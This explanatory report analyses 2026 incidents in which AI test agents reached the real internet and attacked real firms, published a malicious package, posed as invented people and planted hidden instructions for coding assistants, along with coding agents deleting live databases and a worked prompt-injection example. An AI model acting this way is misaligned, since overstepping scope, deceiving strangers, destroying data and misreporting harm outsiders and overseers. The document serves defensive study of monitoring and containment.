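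In August, while preparing transcripts for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. This rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first only because Anthropic had added a huge number of runs in which nobody had asked the model to hack anything.

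### How the connection came to be open

In all the incidents, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and Anthropic says neither company knew.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* partly explains how this could happen. Some of Irregular's tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. The company typically runs thousands of simulations for a customer within 48 to 72 hours, and their settings vary. At that pace, Irregular and the customer can each easily assume that the other has checked the connection. Irregular now plans to document the setup of each test and agree it with the customer.

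The models also reached the internet in different ways. Opus 4.7's machine had a direct connection. Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it internet access, and an internal research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, which were online. A tester who tried to open a public website from the model's own machine might have discovered the problem only in the Opus 4.7 case.

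Irregular's mistake affected several of its customers. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models and the same kind of open connection. Meta confirmed a case the following week. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company would not say whether other clients were affected. Google was also affected and disclosed its case last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

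Irregular describes all these disclosures as one issue that came from a single test scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real web domain. That explanation fits the Opus 4.7 incident but not Anthropic's other cases, which involved different scenarios and no matching name. Withdrawing the one scenario would have left the others just as dangerous while the models could reach the internet.

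### Opus 4.7 attacks a company it describes as real

Opus 4.7's task was to break into an invented company's chat application and find a user's name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then came across a real company with almost the same name. Irregular had checked the invented name for clashes but missed the real domain, which was little known.

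Across the four runs, the model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run it also downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

The model soon described the website and its users as real in its written reasoning, so the statement that there was no internet access explains little here. It carried on because it took the company to be part of the exercise, given that the name matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network. Anthropic later replayed the run up to various points and asked the model whether it had authorisation, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it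 did not have permission.

Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had seen, a method called resampling. The model acted against the real site in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a record that the business was several years old lowered the rate only to 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read information. A note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero. One sentence forbidding access would therefore probably have protected this company.

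### Mythos 5 explains the evidence away

In its exercise, Mythos 5 read a document that told an invented company's staff to install a piece of software from PyPI, the public store for Python software. The software did not exist, so the model created a malicious version and published it there. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new software to inspect it. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

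Publishing the software took a lot of effort. The model needed an email address to register with PyPI and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money for the phone number. Anthropic thinks a person doing the exercise would probably have realised by then that it was no longer just a test.

Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the model can mistake the correct date for an error.

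Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but interpreted them differently once it had a plan that depended on the internet being fake.

The model's false belief is not a very good excuse, because correcting it mostly did not change the model's behaviour. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. It gave up its original route to publishing only when Anthropic inserted a statement explicitly saying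 that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

### A research model stops, perhaps by luck

The test environment automatically shut down the target machine at its 24-hour limit while the research model was still working on its task. The model searched for the target and reached the internet. It tested at length whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. After scanning about 9,000 possible targets, it broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a way to control the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, wrote that the system was out of scope and stopped.

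In July, Anthropic said this was the behaviour it most wanted to see, though it noted that the model had gone too far before stopping. In later replays that started from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

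Giving the model an acceptable way to quit worked far better. In another set of replays, Anthropic added a command for ending a broken task and promised the model that it would not be penalised for using it with a valid reason. The model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This strongly supports the NCSC's advice to tell an agent when it should stop, which an operator can do in a few lines of text.

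The command to end a task also has to work. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but could not because Anthropic had misconfigured the software around the model. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it broke into an outside organisation's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic is less concerned about this model's behaviour than about that of the other models, largely because this one kept trying to end the task.

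### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the program around the model, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. Anthropic pointed out that the models had false information, left through an open connection rather than breaking out, and pursued only the task they had been set.

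Anthropic changed its assessment on 9 September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favours evidence that justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It still found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

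The incidents can be seen as an operational failure because closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them, regardless of the model. But changing the model can also change the outcome while the connection stays open. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and other models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and looked at what they did next. With the same false information, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. Newer models did not always do better, though. Opus 5 almost never held back at the equivalent point in the research model's run.

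Anthropic's own training decisions also count against its July view. It had built some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5. There was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The incidents were failures of both kinds, and the July judgement was too favourable to the model.

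Anthropic was right, however, to be cautious about comparing the three models. It noted that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled experiment, so the newest model's better behaviour did not establish a trend. Anthropic's later simulations do not show steady improvement either. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7 and about a third for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

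Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to other transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, but METR had apparently published no findings by early December. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate and much more limited, based solely on a report Anthropic wrote.

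### Checked limits, written scope and live monitoring

In its August account of its changes, Anthropic admitted it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. By default, a test environment may now connect only to the service that runs the model, which is level 3 on the NCSC's network scale. Testers must verify this restriction before every evaluation.

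A verified level 3 would very probably have prevented all four incidents. It would not have made the tests less realistic, since Anthropic had intended them to run without the internet. Given the routes the models found, the verification has to cover every machine and credential in the exercise. Anthropic partly addresses this in its rules by asking testers to have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, because models that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere.

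The new rules also require every prompt to include a written scope covering targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Irregular says the models' instructions included the target's name and internal addresses, but listing addresses does not make clear that everything else is forbidden. Anthropic wants the boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, while the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

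A written scope would probably have been enough for Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic replayed its run with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The actual run lasted more than 1,800 actions. A scope set out at the start might have steered the model away from its plan before it had invested any effort, but the replays did not test this. They support the NCSC's advice to repeat critical instructions during a long task and its warning not to rely on instructions alone.

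Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It explains that live monitoring of a hacking test is difficult because the logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out. But in a test that should have no internet access, any connection to a public address is a fault, so a monitor can flag it without deciding which attacks are legitimate. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them, and complained that its first reply had not answered.

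One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning but left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An agent's reasoning would have revealed what it was doing at Hugging Face, but operators cannot rely on this and should also monitor network traffic and actions.

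Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. There would have been plenty of time to intervene in the Mythos 5 run, because the model reached the internet at about its 30th action but took until about its 1,400th to publish software that real machines installed.

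## Agents target real people in a UK government test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic never meant its test models to reach it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of AISI's agents tried to deceive strangers online. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 invented several people to try to get malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

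### 122 runs on two simulated networks

AISI tested seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one, in 122 runs overall, to compare the two ranges. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Each agent worked in a virtual machine with unrestricted internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

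The AI Security Institute found 19 actions beyond the intended scope across ten runs. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
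| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Mythos 5's share of affected runs was about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the comparison is uncertain because there were few runs. If every run were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and almost zero to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting actions instead of runs would be a worse measure, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent.

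The runs also affected one another. One Mythos 5 agent left a token, which works like a password, in public view on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code. Agents in other runs found it and took over the account. OpenAI says its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reused a token that another lab's agent had left there, so the model's one bad run might have gone differently if AISI had tested it alone.

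The absence of incidents in the other five models is weak evidence that they are less prone to this behaviour, since AISI ran each of them only about nine times on average. A model as prone to it as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of completing nine independent runs without an incident.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that gives a better comparison of the models. AISI put eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises, with another AI model simulating the outside world. Mythos 5 again did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of 500 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7%. Every exercise began with a record of failed attempts, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

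The newer GPT-6 Astra did it in 32% of runs, though it usually wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated. Anthropic's later models did it in 1% or less. They also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

### A mistaken target and invented supporters

The worst run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, the agent searched the public internet for terms associated with the fictional network. Coincidental matches led it to two real developers who had nothing to do with the test. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically install the next version of their software, which would give it a way in if that version contained its own code.

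Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent proposed a change that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code. It also wrote to the developers under false names and planted hidden instructions on the project's discussion page for any AI coding assistant that might read it.

A stranger warned the maintainer before he refused the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the stranger as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. When Demir said publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, altered the code and used a second account to pose as a user who had checked the change and found it safe. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He resolved his doubt by running the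 code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it.

Demir's doubts are a warning for anyone who relies on human approval. He was right and had the technical skill to check, but two confident comments nearly changed his mind. Running the code gave him evidence that the agent could not refute.

### Why the sandbox did not protect outsiders

No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as AISI intended. But the agents had internet access, so they could open accounts, post comments and send files to strangers without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break through a package service before they could reach Hugging Face.

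On the NCSC's scales, AISI's agents had a fairly high level of compute isolation but were at level 1 for network access. Compute isolation mainly protects the operator, while outsiders depend on the network controls.

In another run, Mythos 5's code executed in at least 53 containers belonging to a GitHub service that updates software components automatically, although AISI found no damage to the underlying infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a server in its own test environment to the public internet. The server held attack code, but the set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted it.

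An ordinary allowlist might not have helped much. AISI gave the agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, and many such tools are on GitHub. An allowlist would probably have included GitHub, where the agent did most of its deceiving. A service-aware proxy suits this case better because it could allow downloads from GitHub while holding new accounts, comments and uploads for a person to approve.

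A disconnected environment would have protected outsiders completely. AISI wanted to match a real attacker's conditions, which is a good reason to let an agent search for tools and information but hardly requires letting it write to strangers.

Willison was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing, but he found the attacks unsurprising given that AISI had also switched off the classifiers. AISI says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It had a recent reason to do so. On 21 July, four days before AISI's agents took their first unsanctioned actions, OpenAI admitted that its own test agents had attacked Hugging Face. The NCSC's advice to reassess an agent's autonomy regularly would be more useful if it also called for a review after any serious incident elsewhere.

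### A task with its entrance forbidden

SC Media reports that AISI gave some agents on the new, harder range the instructions for the old one. According to Gooding, in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs this error made the machine the agents were supposed to attack first off limits. An agent that followed the instructions had no permitted way in.

AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards "more transgressive" solutions, which fits what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the error cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the information needed to solve the task properly.

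The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do on the internet. AISI said it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Järviniemi and colleagues later tested how much difference a prohibition could make. They restarted Mythos 5, in simulation, from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of its work so far, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

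An order therefore worked far better than information, as Anthropic had found when it replayed Opus 4.7's attack on a real company. AISI could have added such an order to its instructions with almost no effort. But the order still failed three times in 25 (12%), far too often for it to be the only protection. The order was also recent in these replays, and the experiment did not measure how well one given at the start would work over 34 hours.

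The NCSC's advice to tell an agent when to stop and ask for help would have been especially useful in the misconfigured runs. If an agent had reported the forbidden entrance, AISI would have avoided both an incident and a wasted run.

### What the agents believed

In August, AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Mythos 5's written reasoning sometimes treated its surroundings as real and sometimes as part of the exercise. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the smaller model Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning seemed to refuse at one point, producing text that declined to assist with social engineering. AISI took this as evidence that the reasoning was deceptive. The apparent refusal is better evidence of how the plan read than of what Mythos 5 believed about its targets.

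AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated, and that its reasons were bad. When they asked the model whether he was real, 90% of its answers cited a file in his project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. The model also argued that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack, which it did not.

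Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Lack of ability would not explain it well, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors.

A false belief only partly explains the behaviour. With enough clarifications in its summary, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued attacking. The evidence is limited because the reasoning and the answers both came from the model under investigation, and the researchers knew little about how Anthropic had trained it. Still, operators can't assume that an agent will stop just because it has correctly described the harm.

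The condensed record of the run also contained errors, such as calling real people "personas", so a guess from the first hours could later reach the model as an established fact. The NCSC warned that compression might remove instructions, and this case adds the danger that it might preserve falsehoods. But more neutral wording would not have been enough, because the researchers used it in all their replays and Mythos 5 still attacked.

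### Three days before the alarm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI also suspended its staff's access to four models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

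That is a good example of what the NCSC means by being able to "pull the plug", and it was much faster than OpenAI managed on 19 July. But the hour is counted from the alert, and the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked or to block their actions. The alert came from a general security tool that detected an unusual kind of traffic, so an agent that deceived people without using Tor might have continued for longer.

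A live monitor that stopped agents from registering accounts under false names could have ended the worst run before the agent submitted any code. The monitor would have to be largely automatic, because the runs took place at all hours and AISI's later review covered 212,840 messages, or about 1,700 per run.

Two other NCSC measures look weaker here. Labelling an agent's traffic helps little if the agent can use Tor, so the operator also has to block Tor and similar services. Giving each agent a unique identity covers the accounts the operator issues, but these agents created and shared their own. One agent posed as a human to appeal against GitHub's suspension of its account.

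### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and drew three lessons. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Monitors must be able to flag or block actions during a run. Test designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could do if that happens. They must also check that the intended route works. By 1 October, AISI had made the promised changes with the NCSC's support and could resume most evaluations.

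The first two lessons closely match the NCSC's advice to deny network access by default and to monitor higher-risk agents in real time. The third resembles threat modelling, but its check that a task is solvable goes beyond what Turner and Infosecurity Magazine report from the August post. That check deserves a place in the formal guidance. AISI's lessons do not include human approval before an agent contacts an outsider. The NCSC's approach would support requiring approval for such a high-impact action, and this requirement would have directly addressed the worst case.

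Better-behaved models would help too, but AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian Signals Directorate gave similar advice in November. Its *Securing AI testing environments* focuses on higher-risk tests, including those with reduced safeguards, and cautions against relying solely on prompts or the model's own protections.

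AISI also began scanning about 40,000 past evaluation samples for similar behaviour. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted law enforcement about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's main anti-hacking law, and received no immediate reply.

Demir's account independently supports the central facts, but most of the evidence comes from AISI and the companies whose models it tested. AISI has been sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which had apparently not appeared by early December.

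## Failures in ordinary business use

The test agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had instructions to attack something, and the testers had removed some of the agents' safeguards. Business agents usually have harmless tasks and keep their normal safeguards, but some have still done serious damage. An agent may wreck its operator's systems with no attacker involved, or an outsider may use an organisation's AI against the organisation.

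Nobody knows how common such failures are. Most known cases became public because a customer complained, an employee talked to a journalist or the loss was too large to hide. They are good evidence of how things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often failures happen.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In the best-known early case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then reported that he could not restore the data, but he tried and recovered it.

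The agent could do this because it worked directly on the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This was the right fix, because Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the NCSC later warned against relying on prompting alone. Network limits would not have helped, because the agent did the damage in the system it was supposed to be working on.

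### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, as its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, that contained the live database. The volume was hosted by Railway, the company that runs PocketOS's systems, and deleting it required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting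 volumes.

Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared too, and PocketOS's next most recent backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

He wrote his account that weekend, before he knew the outcome. Railway had at first indicated that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. But Abdelwahab reported on Railway's blog that the company had since restored all of it. PocketOS could not have counted on a recovery. When another customer asked on Railway's support forum for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee replied that deletions made by that route were immediate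 and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, the interface for programs, which had no such delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now has the same 48-hour window. Other companies' APIs may lack similar safeguards, since companies often design warnings and undo buttons for a person looking at a screen.

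### Who was at fault

Crane mainly blames Railway and Cursor. He says that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations, asked for no confirmation and gave no warning of how much the token could do. Abdelwahab replies that the API checked the credential and carried out the request, as automated scripts have always relied on APIs to do. Both have a point. A confirmation step would break scripts that run unattended, but a delay before permanent deletion protects the customer without requiring anyone to respond. PocketOS also erred by leaving a long-lived token where an agent could read it and keeping no recent backup elsewhere.

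Crane published what he called the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rules. The answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Anthropic later admitted that it had trusted Claude's statements about its own beliefs too much.

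One rule quoted in the confession forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. A request to delete a disk at Railway is not a git command, so an agent could have obeyed that rule and still destroyed the database. Another rule prohibited guessing, which applies to almost any action but doesn't identify specific ones that a computer could block.

A sandbox containing only the files for the job would probably have prevented the loss, because the agent would not have found the token. A short-lived token would have helped if it had expired once PocketOS finished with the domains. Requiring a person to approve deletions would also have helped.

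An allowlist would probably have had to include Railway, so it might have let the deletion request through. A service-aware proxy could have permitted ordinary requests to Railway and held the deletion. An emergency stop was no use because the deletion took only nine seconds. Running the agent in office hours didn't help either. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and it was already complete when Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A recent backup stored separately, a precaution much older than AI agents, would have limited the damage even if every other measure had failed.

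### Amazon's Kiro and the disputed outage

In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, four unnamed people said that part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. They said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

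Amazon published a reply disputing the newspaper's explanation. It said the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The Decoder quotes a similar statement the company gave to Reuters.

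The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and it does not mention the reported deletion or the 13 hours. Amazon explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why Kiro did so. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted it, though most would think hard before deleting a system that customers were using. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of AI tools making more mistakes, but the newspaper reports no figures that outsiders could use to check this.

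Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Employees also said the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

If Amazon is right about the cause, the incident strengthens the case for the NCSC's advice. A separate identity for Kiro, with permission to propose a deletion but not carry it out, would have addressed the fault Amazon describes. Amazon's own remedies include staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which restores a human check. A sandbox would have helped less, because the engineers had asked the agent to change a live service, and it needed access to do so. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times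 mentions any permanent loss of data.

Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the Q Developer incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its published reply called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon therefore seems to accept that something happened but deny that it affected AWS. Too little detail is public to use the incident to test any measure.

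### How prompt injection works

No outsider wanted the PocketOS database gone. With prompt injection, somebody deliberately supplies the text that leads an AI system astray. The NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, gives the example of a system that helps recruiters to sort job applications. An attack on it would go like this:

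1. A developer writes an instruction telling the model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements.
2. A candidate hides a line in their CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV.
3. The program joins the developer's instruction and the CV into one block of text and sends it to the model.
4. The model generates its reply from the whole block. If the hidden line has enough influence, the reply approves the CV.
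5. The program accepts the reply as a genuine assessment and puts the candidate forward for interview.

The candidate did not need a password or access to the employer's system. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker only writes something that the system later reads.

In this example, the harm is one undeserved interview. If the same system could search old applications and send emails, a hidden line might get it to send other people's CVs to a stranger. David C advises designers to assume the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

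### Why the old remedy does not work

Many security specialists see prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, a flaw known for almost 30 years. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website inserts the text from its search box directly into a database command. A visitor can type a name, a punctuation mark that ends the name, and a command to delete the customer list. The database receives one string of text and carries out both the search and the deletion.

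Programmers can fix this completely with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database then treats the text as a name to look for, even if it contains a valid command.

David C argues that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data like the one in a database. A model predicts the next token from the sequence it receives. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, label outside text as data or try to detect attacks. These methods make attacks less likely to work, but they do not create that boundary. Filters that block known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

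He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" and warns buyers about products that claim to stop it. His conclusion is more cautious than the Australian Signals Directorate's view that the problem cannot be fixed. The caution is justified because the argument is based on how current models work and does not rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart.

### Whether a 99% defence is worth having

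Simon Willison (2025) rejects the argument, which he often hears, that a defence that works 99% of the time is still worthwhile because no security measure is perfect. He points out that a correctly used parameterised query works every time, and that no database would be safe if protection against SQL injection were only 99% effective.

The arithmetic supports him when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker could easily make 300 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer.

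A defence that stops 99% of attacks is useful when a successful attack can't achieve much. It also gives the organisation time to notice an attack. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, since attackers usually have to refine their text and the failed tool calls may reveal them. The defence becomes dangerous when an organisation treats it as a reason to give an agent more access. For example, a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a sensible addition to an invoice agent that can only draft payments, but it doesn't justify letting the agent release them.

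### Planning for a model that attackers can fool

David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually repair an ordinary program that outsiders can trick, but they can't fully repair a language model. He therefore wants designers to use fixed rules outside the model to limit what it can do when it is confused.

He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While an invoice agent reads a supplier's email, it could do only what the supplier is allowed to do, such as submit an invoice or look up the supplier's own orders. An instruction planted in the email could not then make the agent reveal the list of other suppliers. But the agent also could not compare the invoice with other suppliers' prices, which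 the firm might want it to do.

David C also points to a more elaborate design that Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the university ETH Zurich, published in 2025. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, with no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the facts that the plan needs. Ordinary software tracks where each fact came from and checks the fact against fixed rules before using it in an action. Planted text therefore cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still make a fact wrong, such as the amount on an invoice.

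David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model if the remaining risk is too high. The August advice is consistent with this view, as it recommends limiting access and warns about built-in safeguards. The NCSC measures most useful against prompt injection reduce what the agent can reach or do without approval. Repeating critical instructions helps less because planted text can contradict them, and an emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

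David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after years in which websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and became rare once safer defaults spread. But SQL injection declined because programmers had a complete fix. If none arrives for prompt injection, any similar decline will have to come from products that give agents little access by default.

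### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. One of Binance's internal AI tools played a part, but the attack took months and most of it was conventional.

The Binance heist began in June, when an engineer on the team that looks after the company's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.

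In September, somebody posing as a project director approached a software engineer, Engineer B, through a genuine job-hunting site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security tools did not recognise, which gave the attackers control of the machine.

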